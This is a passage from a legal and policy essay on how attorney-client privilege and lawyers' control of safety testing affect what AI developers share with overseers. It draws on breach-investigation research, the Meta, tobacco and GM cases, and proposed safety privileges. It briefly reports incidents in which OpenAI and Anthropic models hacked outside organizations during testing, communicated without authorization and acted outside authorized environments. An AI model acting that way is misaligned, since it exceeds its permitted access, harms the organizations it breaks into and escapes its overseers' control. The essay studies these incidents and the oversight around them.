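Rule 407's most important limit for safety work is that several federal appeals courts have refused to apply it to investigations after an accident. A plaintiff might therefore be able to use the developer's report on why the safeguards failed, even if the resulting repair was inadmissible. The rule does not protect the report from before the release. It reflects the view that fear of creating evidence can discourage companies from making their products safer, but it protects only the repair, not the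 finding.

### Whether companies pay for being candid

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic said its own models had hacked three organizations during testing (Fortune, 2026). European Commission officials said on July 31 that they were in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The Commission gained its enforcement powers over such models on August 2.

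By mid-October, the Commission's AI Office had judged the documents volunteered by both companies insufficient and sent them requests for information about the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

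The Commission is asking about the hacking, which the organizations that the models broke into could have reported themselves. The two companies' situation therefore doesn't prove that candor is a mistake, though a cautious general counsel could read it that way, since both admitted serious failures and may now face investigation for them. The Commission has also questioned many companies besides these two. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia.

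Staying silent can also carry risks. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, notes that EU rules require providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted by The Next Web, says that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking a model evaluation "is finable on its own". Incomplete answers can also lead to fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

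The companies may have a good defense, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that theory, it will want to know what each company's testers had found before the models escaped, and what the company did about it.

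The EU could do more to reward companies for reporting their own violations. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, national authorities setting fines are to consider whether the company reported the violation itself. Article 101, which covers the Commission's fines on providers of general-purpose models, mentions the gravity and duration of the violation and any commitments the company has made, but not self-reporting. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, so it could still give OpenAI and Anthropic credit for what they disclosed voluntarily, but Article 101 doesn't require it to.

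## Whether routing safety work through lawyers weakens oversight

A developer that expects to be penalized for candor may put lawyers in charge of its testing. The lawyers would then also decide what staff write down and who reads it, which could leave the council, and even the company's own managers, knowing less. The most detailed evidence on this comes from cybersecurity, where lawyers have run technical investigations for years.

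### What lawyers changed in breach investigations

For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people who help companies prevent or respond to hacking. The interviews took place by video between 2020 and 2022 and lasted 30 to 60 minutes each. Twenty-three interviewees were lawyers who manage responses to data breaches, and the others included forensic investigators, insurers and regulators. The researchers found many of the lawyers through insurers' lists of approved law firms, and interviewed lawyers from 70% of the firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers.

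The biggest reported change was that many investigations no longer produced a written report. All 23 lawyers said they did not always encourage one, and about half routinely told investigators not to write one. Several had changed their practice after the Capital One ruling in 2020. One estimated that about 75% of cases had produced a report before the ruling and that at least 75% now produced none. An investigator said lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

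Lawyers were more willing to commission a written report when a company had been hacked despite good security, and avoided one when its security had been very poor or a lawsuit was likely. One lawyer said some findings are "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". Companies therefore have the least complete records of the breaches they could learn most from, and an outsider who read only the reports would think their security was better than it was.

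When lawyers did allow a report, they shaped it closely. One lawyer gave investigators the guideline "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator remembered arguing for two or three days with lawyers who didn't want the report to state that a particular server was vulnerable.

Lawyers worried especially about written recommendations. If investigators list nine fixes and the client makes only three, a later breach may exploit a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, and the list will help prove negligence. Many lawyers thought oral advice was enough, but the investigators disagreed. One pointed out that nobody can read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them, and that the person who hears the advice may leave the company before anyone acts on it. IT directors also lose a document they could use to persuade managers to pay for better security.

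Most of the lawyers limited strategic discussions to a small group of decision makers. The employees who knew the company's systems best often had to leave a call after answering questions. Some lawyers insisted on being copied on every email. An investigator complained that evidence could disappear while a request went through the lawyer to the client.

Outsiders got even less information. Insurers pay for many of these investigations but almost never receive the findings in writing. One insurance broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but refused to let them keep copies or take photos. Some lawyers thought sharing a report with an insurer probably would not waive privilege, but advised against it because no court had settled the question. The general counsel in the example could refuse the council for the same reason.

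When dealing with regulators, some lawyers considered what the agency could do to their client. One always complied with the Securities and Exchange Commission, because damaging that relationship would hurt the client more than a waiver. Many thought it wasn't worth complying with requests from the Federal Trade Commission, which they considered either too short-staffed to bring a case or harsh no matter how much a company cooperated. A voluntary council has less power than either agency, so a lawyer who reasons this way would have little reason to give it anything.

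The lawyers also had influence over the investigators, because law firms often choose which forensic company to hire. One investigator called the lawyer running the response "the most important client". Others were wary of suggesting tests that the lawyers hadn't asked for.

Few companies seem to follow the advice to keep separate legal and business reports. The great majority of the lawyers said that running two investigations after a breach was not common practice. Target ran two, but the payment card companies had required one of them. If AI developers behave like hacked companies, some that hire lawyers to direct testing won't pay for a second set of tests that they can show to overseers.

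### How far to trust the interviews

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what caused it. The percentages are the participants' own estimates. The researchers sought out people known for breach work, then others whom those people recommended, and did not interview companies' in-house general counsels. They didn't record the calls because that would have made participants uncomfortable, but one researcher took notes on each call, and participants could correct a summary of the findings.

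Some of the study's sources also had a stake in their answers. Investigators sell reports and follow-up work, and several lawyers dismissed their recommendations as marketing. Lawyers who specialize in breaches benefit when clients think privilege is essential. The study gives good evidence that lawyers changed the paperwork, but its evidence that security suffered is weaker because it didn't measure whether companies without written reports were hacked again more often.

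The cause is more complicated than the study's title suggests. Some practices, such as limiting who could read a report and hiring an unfamiliar forensic company, were attempts to win privilege. But lawyers became much more reluctant to commission reports after a court denied protection to one. The Chamber and NetChoice predicted this kind of self-censorship without citing evidence, and the study's interviews provide some. So making privilege harder to get might not give overseers more to read. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that confidentiality should not depend on hiring a lawyer.

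### How AI testing differs from a breach

The safety team's 30-page report is more like a security test before a breach than an investigation after one, because nobody has been hurt or is threatening to sue. The study found less interference with such tests than with investigations. Most of the lawyers thought they would have trouble keeping the test results out of a lawsuit. The health insurer Premera Blue Cross had already lost on this point in court. It had put its lawyers in charge of regular technology audits, but the judge considered the audits normal business and the resulting documents ordinary.

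Some lawyers toned down or withheld the results of these tests instead. One removed "unrealistic deadlines or dramatic language" before sending assessments to clients. Another received a terrible assessment and told the testers to leave it as a draft permanently. A third said that particularly negative reports never reached the client, so the managers responsible for security didn't see them either.

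Even so, most of the people interviewed doubted that fear of lawsuits stopped companies from testing. They thought preventing an attack was worth far more than avoiding a damaging document. If AI developers think the same way, lawyers are more likely to soften a capability assessment than to prevent the tests. "The model gives real help" might become "the model provides some relevant information", and a council that saw only the final version wouldn't know anything had changed. Its members could ask the lead tester whether the wording still reflects the team's view.

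Other differences also suggest that lawyers would interfere less at AI developers than at hacked companies. Cyber insurers often send a hacked company straight to a law firm, but a developer testing its own model has no similar reason to call one first. The developer also has more time to write up its results because it isn't trying to stop an ongoing attack. The leading developers have publicly committed to assessing their models for dangerous abilities, so a missing assessment would be easier to notice than a missing breach report.

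The comparison is closer after an incident. Suppose an attacker has used the model to injure people and the developer wants to know why its safeguards failed. Its lawyers expect lawsuits, as they would after a breach, and may tell the safety team to explain the failure only by phone. The council would then have little in writing about the failure when it most needs to understand it.

### Meta's research on teenagers

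The closest known case in the technology industry concerns Meta's research on its teenage users. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. Meta handed over documents in discovery, then took back four after the District pointed out that they might contain legal advice. The four documents were messages between Meta researchers, dated November 2022 to July 2023. Meta was already facing a large group of federal lawsuits in California over teenagers' mental health.

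Judge Yvonne Williams read the four documents privately and wrote in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* (October 2025) that lawyers had told researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research. In two of the documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of their research. Those parts showed that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development, and government investigators could have used them against the company. The third document was about lawyers' efforts, prompted by the lawsuits, to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth recounted legal advice on a presentation about teenagers' exposure to harmful content. The researchers had planned to give it to Meta's executives, so the advice could have affected what top management learned.

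Williams rejected two of the District's three arguments. She did not accept that Meta had given up its privilege by describing the documents too vaguely in court. She also found that an executive's public denial that Meta buried research it disliked did not waive the privilege, because the denial revealed no legal advice.

The District won on the crime-fraud exception. Under D.C. law, it had to show probable cause to believe that Meta had consulted lawyers for help with a crime or fraud and had misused their advice. D.C. courts also apply the exception to other misconduct that is "fundamentally inconsistent with the basic premises of the adversary system". Williams found probable cause that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability while lawsuits over the same conduct were pending. In her view, privilege is meant to let lawyers talk their clients out of wrongdoing, and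 advice like this does the opposite. She gave Meta seven days to produce the documents.

Probable cause is a much lower standard than the one a plaintiff must meet at trial. Williams wrote in a footnote that she was not deciding whether Meta had acted on its lawyers' advice to commit a crime, fraud or other misconduct. Meta called the messages "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025).

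Meta's denial is compatible with much of what Williams described. A researcher can leave a finding out of a report, or never run a study, without destroying anything, but executives or regulators who read the report would still miss the finding. But the four documents contain researchers' accounts of what lawyers had told them, and a lawyer may have a good reason for asking someone to remove a sentence, for example because the data might not support it.

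The plaintiffs in the California federal litigation submitted Williams's order to the court. But in January 2026, two California courts refused to apply the crime-fraud exception against Meta. Neither had to follow a trial judge in Washington, so a company can win on this question in one court and lose in another.

Meta then asked the District of Columbia Court of Appeals for a writ of mandamus, an exceptional order that would have forced the trial court to cancel two discovery orders. The appeals court refused in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the court as saying it would intervene only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Under that standard, the court could refuse without deciding whether Williams was right.

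Williams's order gives an AI developer's general counsel a reason not to have safety findings deleted, even if other courts disagree with it. Suppose the general counsel tells the safety team to delete "the model gives real help" because a regulator might use it. If a judge later applied the crime-fraud exception, a plaintiff could show the jury both the deleted sentence and the instruction to delete it, and the instruction would probably do more damage. The risk would be greatest after an attack, since Williams relied on the fact that Meta was already being sued. Asking the team to correct an error should be much safer, especially if the lawyer records the reason.

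### Tobacco and General Motors

The tobacco industry gave its lawyers far more control over research than anyone has shown at Meta. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), Judge Gladys Kessler found after trial that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. She wrote that their lawyers "directed scientists as to what research they should and should not undertake" and vetted scientific papers to protect the industry. The companies hid behind what she called "baseless assertions of the attorney client privilege".

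Kessler's findings are much firmer than Williams's, because she heard the evidence from both sides. But the tobacco companies were running a coordinated fraud, and their lawyers helped plan it. Her opinion is therefore good evidence of how badly lawyers can distort research, but weak evidence of how often lawyers at other companies do so.

In 2014, General Motors (GM) recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. In his report to GM's board, Valukas wrote that some employees had taken no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want them to. He did not trace this belief to an order from any particular lawyer.

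The same thing could happen at an AI developer without anybody intending it. If testers hear that a colleague's comment ended up in a lawsuit, they may start discussing bad results only in person. The general counsel could reduce this risk by telling them in writing to keep notes of safety meetings.

### Lawyers who push a problem upward

Lawyers can also make a company pay attention to a danger. GM's in-house lawyers handled claims from many separate crashes, so they were well placed to notice that airbags kept failing. In July 2011, they called a meeting to get engineers to investigate. The investigation moved slowly, and GM's general counsel did not learn about the problem until early 2014. An engineer working for a plaintiff found a crucial piece of the explanation in 2013, when he discovered that GM had changed the ignition switch without giving it a new part number.

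Some of the breach lawyers also helped get security problems fixed. One presented the investigators' recommendations at a board meeting. A lawyer who describes a weakness as a legal risk may get a repair funded when the IT department couldn't by itself. A few lawyers still wanted recommendations in writing, and one thought a judge would see a missing report as an obvious attempt to hide information from plaintiffs.

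The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.13, which most states have adopted in some form, normally requires a company's lawyers to report certain lawbreaking to higher management, and to the board if necessary. The rule applies when a lawyer knows that someone in the company is breaking the law in a way likely to cause the company substantial injury. Williams cited a remark attributed to the lawyer and statesman Elihu Root that about half of a decent lawyer's work is telling clients that they are being very foolish and should stop.

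In the example, the general counsel might do more good than the advisory council, which the directors can ignore. Directors who hear from their own lawyer that a release could lead to punitive damages have a strong reason to delay it. But Rule 1.13 would not require the general counsel to warn the board about a dangerous model if releasing it was legal, and a warning to the board would not reach the council. The developer could get most of the benefit of involving its lawyers by letting them read every assessment but not decide who else may read it.

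### Anthropic's trust

Overseers can also remain uninformed when no lawyer restricts what they receive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that can choose members of the company's board. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires management to promptly send the trust each risk report it approves, along with the internal feedback on it, and to brief the trust regularly on capability test results.

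The trust can also require an outside review of all or part of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewer. The review can be public or private. Between them, the reviewers would see every section of the report, except what Anthropic has to remove to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

Anthropic published a new risk report on August 14, 2026. The trust had not asked for an outside review of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) also wrote that the trust had not used its power to request one, and would have asked for a review next time "at minimum".

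Neither account gives the trust's reasons. Its members may have been satisfied with the report, or the power may have been too new, since Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to governance and review among the company's policy revisions since the previous report. They may also have thought outsiders were already checking enough. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of the February report, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and supplied a draft of an internal review. A right to information helps only if the overseer uses it, though the trust's inaction is not evidence that it was careless.

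The August report also describes a danger that Anthropic had missed. The company uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so nobody reviewed the conversations at the time.

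When Anthropic later searched these platforms, it found no clearly concerning misuse. But it had not considered them as a source of risk in its February risk report, and it has since raised its estimate of the risk its models posed at the time from very low to low. The trust could not have learned about the gap by reading the February report, but an auditor who inspected the platforms might have found it.

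Warnings inside a company can also fail to reach the people who need them. In a September 2026 letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted that an OpenAI team had seen the company's models communicating without authorization as early as late May. Nobody passed on how serious this was, and the Hugging Face hack became public in July. Casar also wrote that the first of Anthropic's hacking incidents went undetected for about three months. The letter doesn't blame lawyers in either case.

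### Whether AI developers have withheld assessments this way

As of December 2026, no public evidence shows that an AI developer has withheld a capability assessment from outside overseers by claiming privilege. OpenAI claimed privilege over messages about model safety, and Workday claimed it over its bias tests, but both made these claims against people who had sued them.

Casar's complaint describes the closest thing to a refusal. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs he requested and had not fully answered most of his questions, including one about how often its models had acted outside their authorized environments. But his letter doesn't mention privilege, and it is about incidents rather than a capability assessment. A company is also not legally obliged to answer a letter from one member of Congress.

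A footnote in Anthropic's policy lets the company redact information from an outside reviewer's copy if sharing it would endanger legal privilege. This would cover the general counsel's three pages and perhaps tests that lawyers commissioned. Anthropic expects such redactions to be uncommon, and the policy does not allow them merely because information is sensitive or might leak.

The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an overseer may never learn that lawyers withheld something. A council that gets an oral briefing can't tell whether the company has a written report, and if it does find out, its confidentiality agreement may stop it from complaining in public. Outsiders know about the breach lawyers' habits mainly because researchers interviewed them. Similar interviews with testers, in-house lawyers and overseers at AI developers would be much better evidence than the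 public record.

The council in the example could ask the general counsel whether lawyers have commissioned any tests of the model that the council hasn't seen, and whether anyone has told the safety team not to write something down. The general counsel could answer the first question without revealing legal advice, because the fact that a test took place is not privileged. The second is harder to answer if the instruction was itself legal advice, but a refusal would give the council good reason to worry.

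## The case for a legal protection that survives sharing

The general counsel is right that sending the council three pages of legal advice would probably waive privilege, but the council also has a point, since its members can't judge a release from a half-page summary. A third view is that the law should change to let a company show findings to named overseers without losing its protection against everyone else.

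Lawmakers could do this in two ways. A no-waiver rule would let a shared document keep whatever protection it already had. It would make the three pages safe to send but would not protect the other 27, which a plaintiff can demand whether or not the council has seen them. A safety privilege would also protect the safety team's own findings, even if no lawyer had been involved. US courts have debated a similar privilege, called "self-critical analysis", since 1970.

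### Why courts rarely protect self-criticism

After Frank Bredice died in December 1966, the plaintiff in a malpractice suit asked Doctors Hospital for the minutes of any staff meetings about his death. The body that accredited hospitals required doctors to meet at least monthly to review selected deaths, infections and errors in diagnosis. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc* (1970), Judge Corcoran of the federal trial court in Washington refused to make the hospital hand over the minutes. He reasoned that doctors would stop criticizing one another constructively if a plaintiff could later use a suggestion in court as "a denunciation of a colleague's conduct". A plaintiff who showed exceptional need could still obtain such minutes.

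Corcoran's reasoning would also apply to testers who argue over whether a result is dangerous. But the doctors were reviewing treatment that had ended, and he stressed that their meetings were not part of current patient care. The developer's report helps managers make a pending decision.

By 1995, most states had passed laws protecting hospital peer review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995). Judges have been less willing to create such protection themselves. In 2001, a doctor wanted hospital peer reviews for his lawsuit, and the Fourth Circuit declined to create a protection even for those.

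The most important ruling for a California developer came from a lawsuit by Kevin Dowling, first mate of the cruise ship S.S. Independence, who injured his back in 1988 when he slipped on deck. He blamed oil leaking from a roller chock, a device that keeps mooring lines from rubbing against the hull. The ship's safety committee had discussed the leak the year before, but the company gave him only heavily redacted excerpts from four meetings. The trial judge ruled that the rest was privileged, and the jury found that the company had not been negligent.

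In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992), the Ninth Circuit ordered a new trial and told the company to produce the minutes. Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall held that even if a privilege for self-criticism exists, which she did not decide, it would not cover voluntary, routine safety reviews before an accident.

Hall's main reason was that companies would carry out these reviews anyway, to avoid lawsuits and a reputation for being unsafe. She pointed out that carmakers kept testing even after an internal memo cost Ford enormous punitive damages in the Pinto case. She thought it "perverse" to assume that fear of a hypothetical lawsuit would discourage the reviews meant to prevent it. The minutes would also be invaluable to a plaintiff, because they could show whether the company considered the leak dangerous and assigned anyone to fix it.

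The developer's 27 pages are close to the kind of review that Hall refused to protect. But her argument is mainly about whether companies look for dangers, not whether they write down everything they find.

Hall treated investigations after an accident differently, because she thought the threat of disclosure was more likely to stifle them. She cited with approval a ruling that let Amtrak withhold the opinions and recommendations in an accident report. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes another trial court that protected a company's investigative files, except for basic facts such as the date and place of the accident.

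Hall also acknowledged that it may be unfair to make a company give an opponent a damning self-assessment that the government required it to write. This argument didn't help the cruise line, which had reviewed its ship voluntarily. It might help a developer that has to assess catastrophic risks under California's SB 53, if a court accepted the privilege at all.

Even then, the privilege might not survive sharing. Hall added a requirement that the company expected to keep the document confidential and actually did so. The developer could argue that a document shared with five readers bound by contract is still confidential, but a general counsel who already worries about waiver is unlikely to rely on that argument.

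### Three statutes that protect shared information

Congress can settle such questions in advance, and it has done so for hospitals, banks and companies that share information about cyberattacks.

| Statute | What it protects | Who may receive it | Can plaintiffs still get the facts? | Did sharing increase? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Analyses and data that a healthcare provider prepares for a patient safety organization and sends to it | The organization and, under exceptions, accreditors, approved researchers and the Food and Drug Administration | Yes, from medical records and other original records | Many hospitals take part, but nobody has shown how much the act changed |
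| Bank-examiner provision, 12 U.S.C. § 1828(x) | Any privilege the material already had | US and foreign bank supervisors and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Yes, because it creates no new privilege | Hard to tell, since examiners can demand records anyway |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Technical information about cyber threats and defenses | Federal agencies and other companies, but the no-waiver rule covers only the government | Yes, in lawsuits that are not about the sharing | Industry reported slower sharing when the act lapsed |

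The Patient Safety Act comes closest to a safety privilege. A hospital can study its mistakes with a patient safety organization, an outside body on a federal list. Under title 42 of the U.S. Code, the analysis the hospital sends to the organization is privileged, and it generally stays privileged when the organization shares it with someone the act permits to see it. A judge can allow its use in a criminal case only after privately confirming that it contains evidence of a crime that is not reasonably available elsewhere.

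Medical records, and anything a hospital keeps separately, remain open to discovery even if the hospital has reported them to the organization. The developer's 14 pages of results resemble original records. The 13 pages of interpretation and recommendations look more like protected analysis, but the safety team wrote them for management, so they exist separately from anything it sends to an overseer. A law copied directly from the act might therefore protect none of the 27 pages, and the team would have to write another analysis specifically for the overseer.

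The council might not qualify as a recipient either. A patient safety organization must have qualified staff and genuine contracts with more than one provider, and it can't be part of a health insurer. A council that advises only the developer that created it would fail the equivalent test. An evaluator with several developers as clients could pass. An AI statute would need a similar rule to prevent a company from appointing a few friendly advisers and claiming protection for whatever it showed them.

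Evidence that the act works is mixed. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) surveyed hospitals for its 2019 report *Patient Safety Organizations*. More than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization, and 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent further incidents. The 80% figure reflects the impressions of hospitals that chose to take part and does not compare reporting before and after the act.

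HHS OIG was more critical in *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), finding little research on whether the program had made patients safer nationwide. The share of hospitalized Medicare patients harmed by their care was 27% in 2008, when the first organizations began work, and 25% ten years later. One organization said it collected 500,000 reports a year, but the program's national database received only about 200,000 in 2022, from three organizations.

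Some hospitals stay out of the program because they don't trust the privilege to hold up in court, and state courts have interpreted it in conflicting ways. An AI developer's lawyers might be just as cautious about a new statute until judges had enforced it consistently for some years.

The banking provision is purely a no-waiver rule. Lathrop GPM's *Commercial Financial Services Brief* explains that without it, banks would have to choose between making mandatory disclosures to their regulators and keeping their privilege. The provision's text, as quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*, covers "any information" that a person submits to a bank supervisor. The law firm K&L Gates contrasts the provision with *Pacific Pictures*, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to recognize selective waiver.

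A similar rule for AI could let a developer show legal advice to a government institute or a certified evaluator without waiving privilege. Plaintiffs would lose little, as Judge Boggs argued when defending selective waiver, but overseers might not gain much either, because the general counsel's three pages are the part of the report that the council needs least.

According to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*, the 2015 cybersecurity act (CISA 2015) exempts what companies share from the Freedom of Information Act, limits their liability for sharing it and keeps sharing from waiving privilege. Schwarcz and colleagues note that the waiver protection applies only to information companies send through a particular Department of Homeland Security process, after removing personal details. The act also doesn't stop plaintiffs from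 obtaining the same information for an unrelated lawsuit. A developer could use the act to share details of an attack on its own systems, but probably not a finding that its model helps with a biological task.

CISA 2015 is also temporary. Congress extended it to September 30, 2026, in a spending law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*. A stopgap measure now keeps it in force until December 11, and industry groups want it to last until 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. The main obstacle, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech.

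The act's lapse in 2025 gave a rough idea of what companies do without such protection. Sharing slowed but did not collapse, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). The security chief of a health-industry group said companies had become less willing to share threat information with the government, and others in industry reported consulting lawyers more before sharing. These accounts are weak evidence of how much the law achieves, because industry wants it renewed, but they suggest that a no-waiver rule mainly reduces delay and legal caution.

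### A privilege that begins with an incident

Schwarcz and colleagues want to combine a new privilege with a no-waiver rule. The privilege would cover a company's work to understand and fix a breach by hackers, regardless of who did that work. Even messages among the company's own technical staff would be covered, so the company would not need to put a lawyer in charge. The no-waiver rule would let the company share its reports with insurers, regulators, auditors and business partners without losing the privilege. Insurers could then demand a full written report before paying a claim, and the company could no longer object that sharing it would help plaintiffs.

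They also suggest an evidence rule modeled on Rule 407, which would stop plaintiffs from using a company's response to a breach as proof that its earlier security was poor. The privilege would protect an entire report, including recommendations the company never followed. The evidence rule would cover facts a court might not consider privileged, such as whether the company added stronger login checks after the breach.

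In return, companies would have to collect and disclose more evidence. A 2022 law already requires operators of critical infrastructure, such as energy and healthcare companies, to report certain cyber incidents to the Department of Homeland Security. Schwarcz and colleagues would consider extending that duty to all severe incidents. A more ambitious option is a separate system to preserve server logs, files and disk copies, which plaintiffs would receive in discovery. Automated tools could turn some of this material into reports for plaintiffs and regulators who lack the expertise to analyze it.

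An AI version would be most useful after an attack. The safety team could write a candid report on why the safeguards failed and send it to the council. In exchange, the developer would have to keep the attacker's conversations, the safeguard settings and the model version the attacker used. The plaintiffs' experts could run tests on that version, even if the developer had since withdrawn it.

The proposal would not protect the 30-page report, because the privilege excludes security work done before an incident. Schwarcz and colleagues found little sign in their interviews that fear of disclosure seriously harms this work. They worry that a wider privilege would deprive plaintiffs and regulators of evidence that a company was careless. It could also encourage companies to hire consultants for routine scans just to make the results privileged.

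Two earlier proposals would cover work done before an attack. Jeff Kosseff, a cybersecurity law scholar, argued in 2016 for a broad privilege for communications between companies and cybersecurity professionals. The Sedona Conference proposed a protection that an opponent could overcome by showing a substantial need for the material. Ordinary waiver rules would apply to both, except that under the Sedona proposal a company could give material to criminal investigators without waiving the protection. Either proposal, if adapted to AI, could protect the developer's report until the developer showed it to the council.

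### AI bills and the researchers' safe harbor

No prominent US AI bill of 2025 or 2026 appears to include a no-waiver rule or a safety privilege for capability assessments. SB 53's exemption from public-records requests does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the developer's own copy of an assessment. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield developers from some lawsuits if they published certain documents about their models, but it would not limit what plaintiffs can get in discovery.

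AI researchers also use the term "safe harbor" for a different kind of protection. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies promise not to sue independent researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. A university biologist who discovered the dangerous ability could then report it with less fear of the developer. The promise would not protect the developer's own report from a plaintiff.

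### What injured people could lose

The main objection to a safety privilege is that it could hide a known danger from the people it injured. Hall warned in *Dowling* that a privilege for product safety reviews would put "a nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs who must prove malice to win punitive damages. It would also make it much harder to prove that a manufacturer concealed a health hazard. In the example, the families of people killed in an attack might never learn that the safety team had advised against the release.

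Experts at a patient safety group told HHS OIG that some hospitals may already be misusing their privilege to avoid responsibility for harming patients. A hospital would be doing this if it reported a mistake solely to hide it from the patient's family. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens.

Supporters can reply that a privilege may cover analysis without covering facts, as the Patient Safety Act does. The families could still get the 14 pages of results and question the lead tester, and their own expert could explain how much danger the results showed. That might be enough for an ordinary negligence claim.

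For punitive damages it might not be. The best evidence that managers disregarded a known risk would be the four pages advising them to hold the model back. Supporters would call those pages analysis, but it is also a fact that the team told the chief executive not to release the model and the chief executive released it anyway. A statute that protects "analysis but not facts" without addressing this case would leave judges to decide the question that matters most to both sides.

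Lawmakers could protect drafts and comments but not the final recommendation. Testers could then argue freely, and a jury could still see what they told management in the end. Lawmakers could instead protect the recommendation only if management followed it. That would give managers a reason to take the advice, but those who expected to reject it might tell the team not to put it in writing. Either rule would therefore work better alongside a legal duty to write an assessment and give it to an overseer.

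A no-waiver rule is easier to justify than a safety privilege because it takes almost nothing from plaintiffs. The case for a safety privilege is reasonably good after an incident, because the breach interviews suggest that companies put much less in writing then. The case is weak for assessments done before a release.

### What a developer can do now

The developer doesn't need a new statute to inform its council, because 27 of the 30 pages were never privileged. The general counsel could write the legal advice as a separate memo, with its own list of readers, instead of attaching it to the safety team's report. This is much cheaper than running two investigations, as Target did, because the developer needs only one set of tests. Nobody whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed endorsed running two investigations to protect confidentiality, and lawyers considered it too costly and unnecessary.

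Council members should sign confidentiality agreements before they read anything. A useful clause would require them to tell the developer promptly about any subpoena, so that the developer could object or seek a protective order before they responded. The agreement should also state that members may answer a valid subpoena and report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, since they might otherwise be unsure whether staying silent was required or illegal.

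The members could then read the report under supervision, with the lead tester available to answer questions. An oral briefing alone is a poor substitute. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that, after a breach, auditors asked him whether the hackers had compromised the system that held the company's financial records. He said no without giving any evidence. A council member who had the transcripts could check an answer like that. Members should assume that a plaintiff may eventually read their notes.

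The developer and the council should agree on redaction rules before the tests begin, so that nobody can invent a new reason to redact after a bad result. The rules might allow the developer to remove legal advice, specific trade secrets, a supplier's confidential material and details that would help an attacker, but not a passage that is merely embarrassing or likely to hurt the company in court. The developer would mark each redaction and give the reason. One council member, or an outside expert whom the council trusts, would read the removed text, except for any legal advice, under stricter terms and tell the others whether it would change their conclusions. In the biological example, the developer could remove a list of reagents but would have to keep the sentence "the model gives real help".
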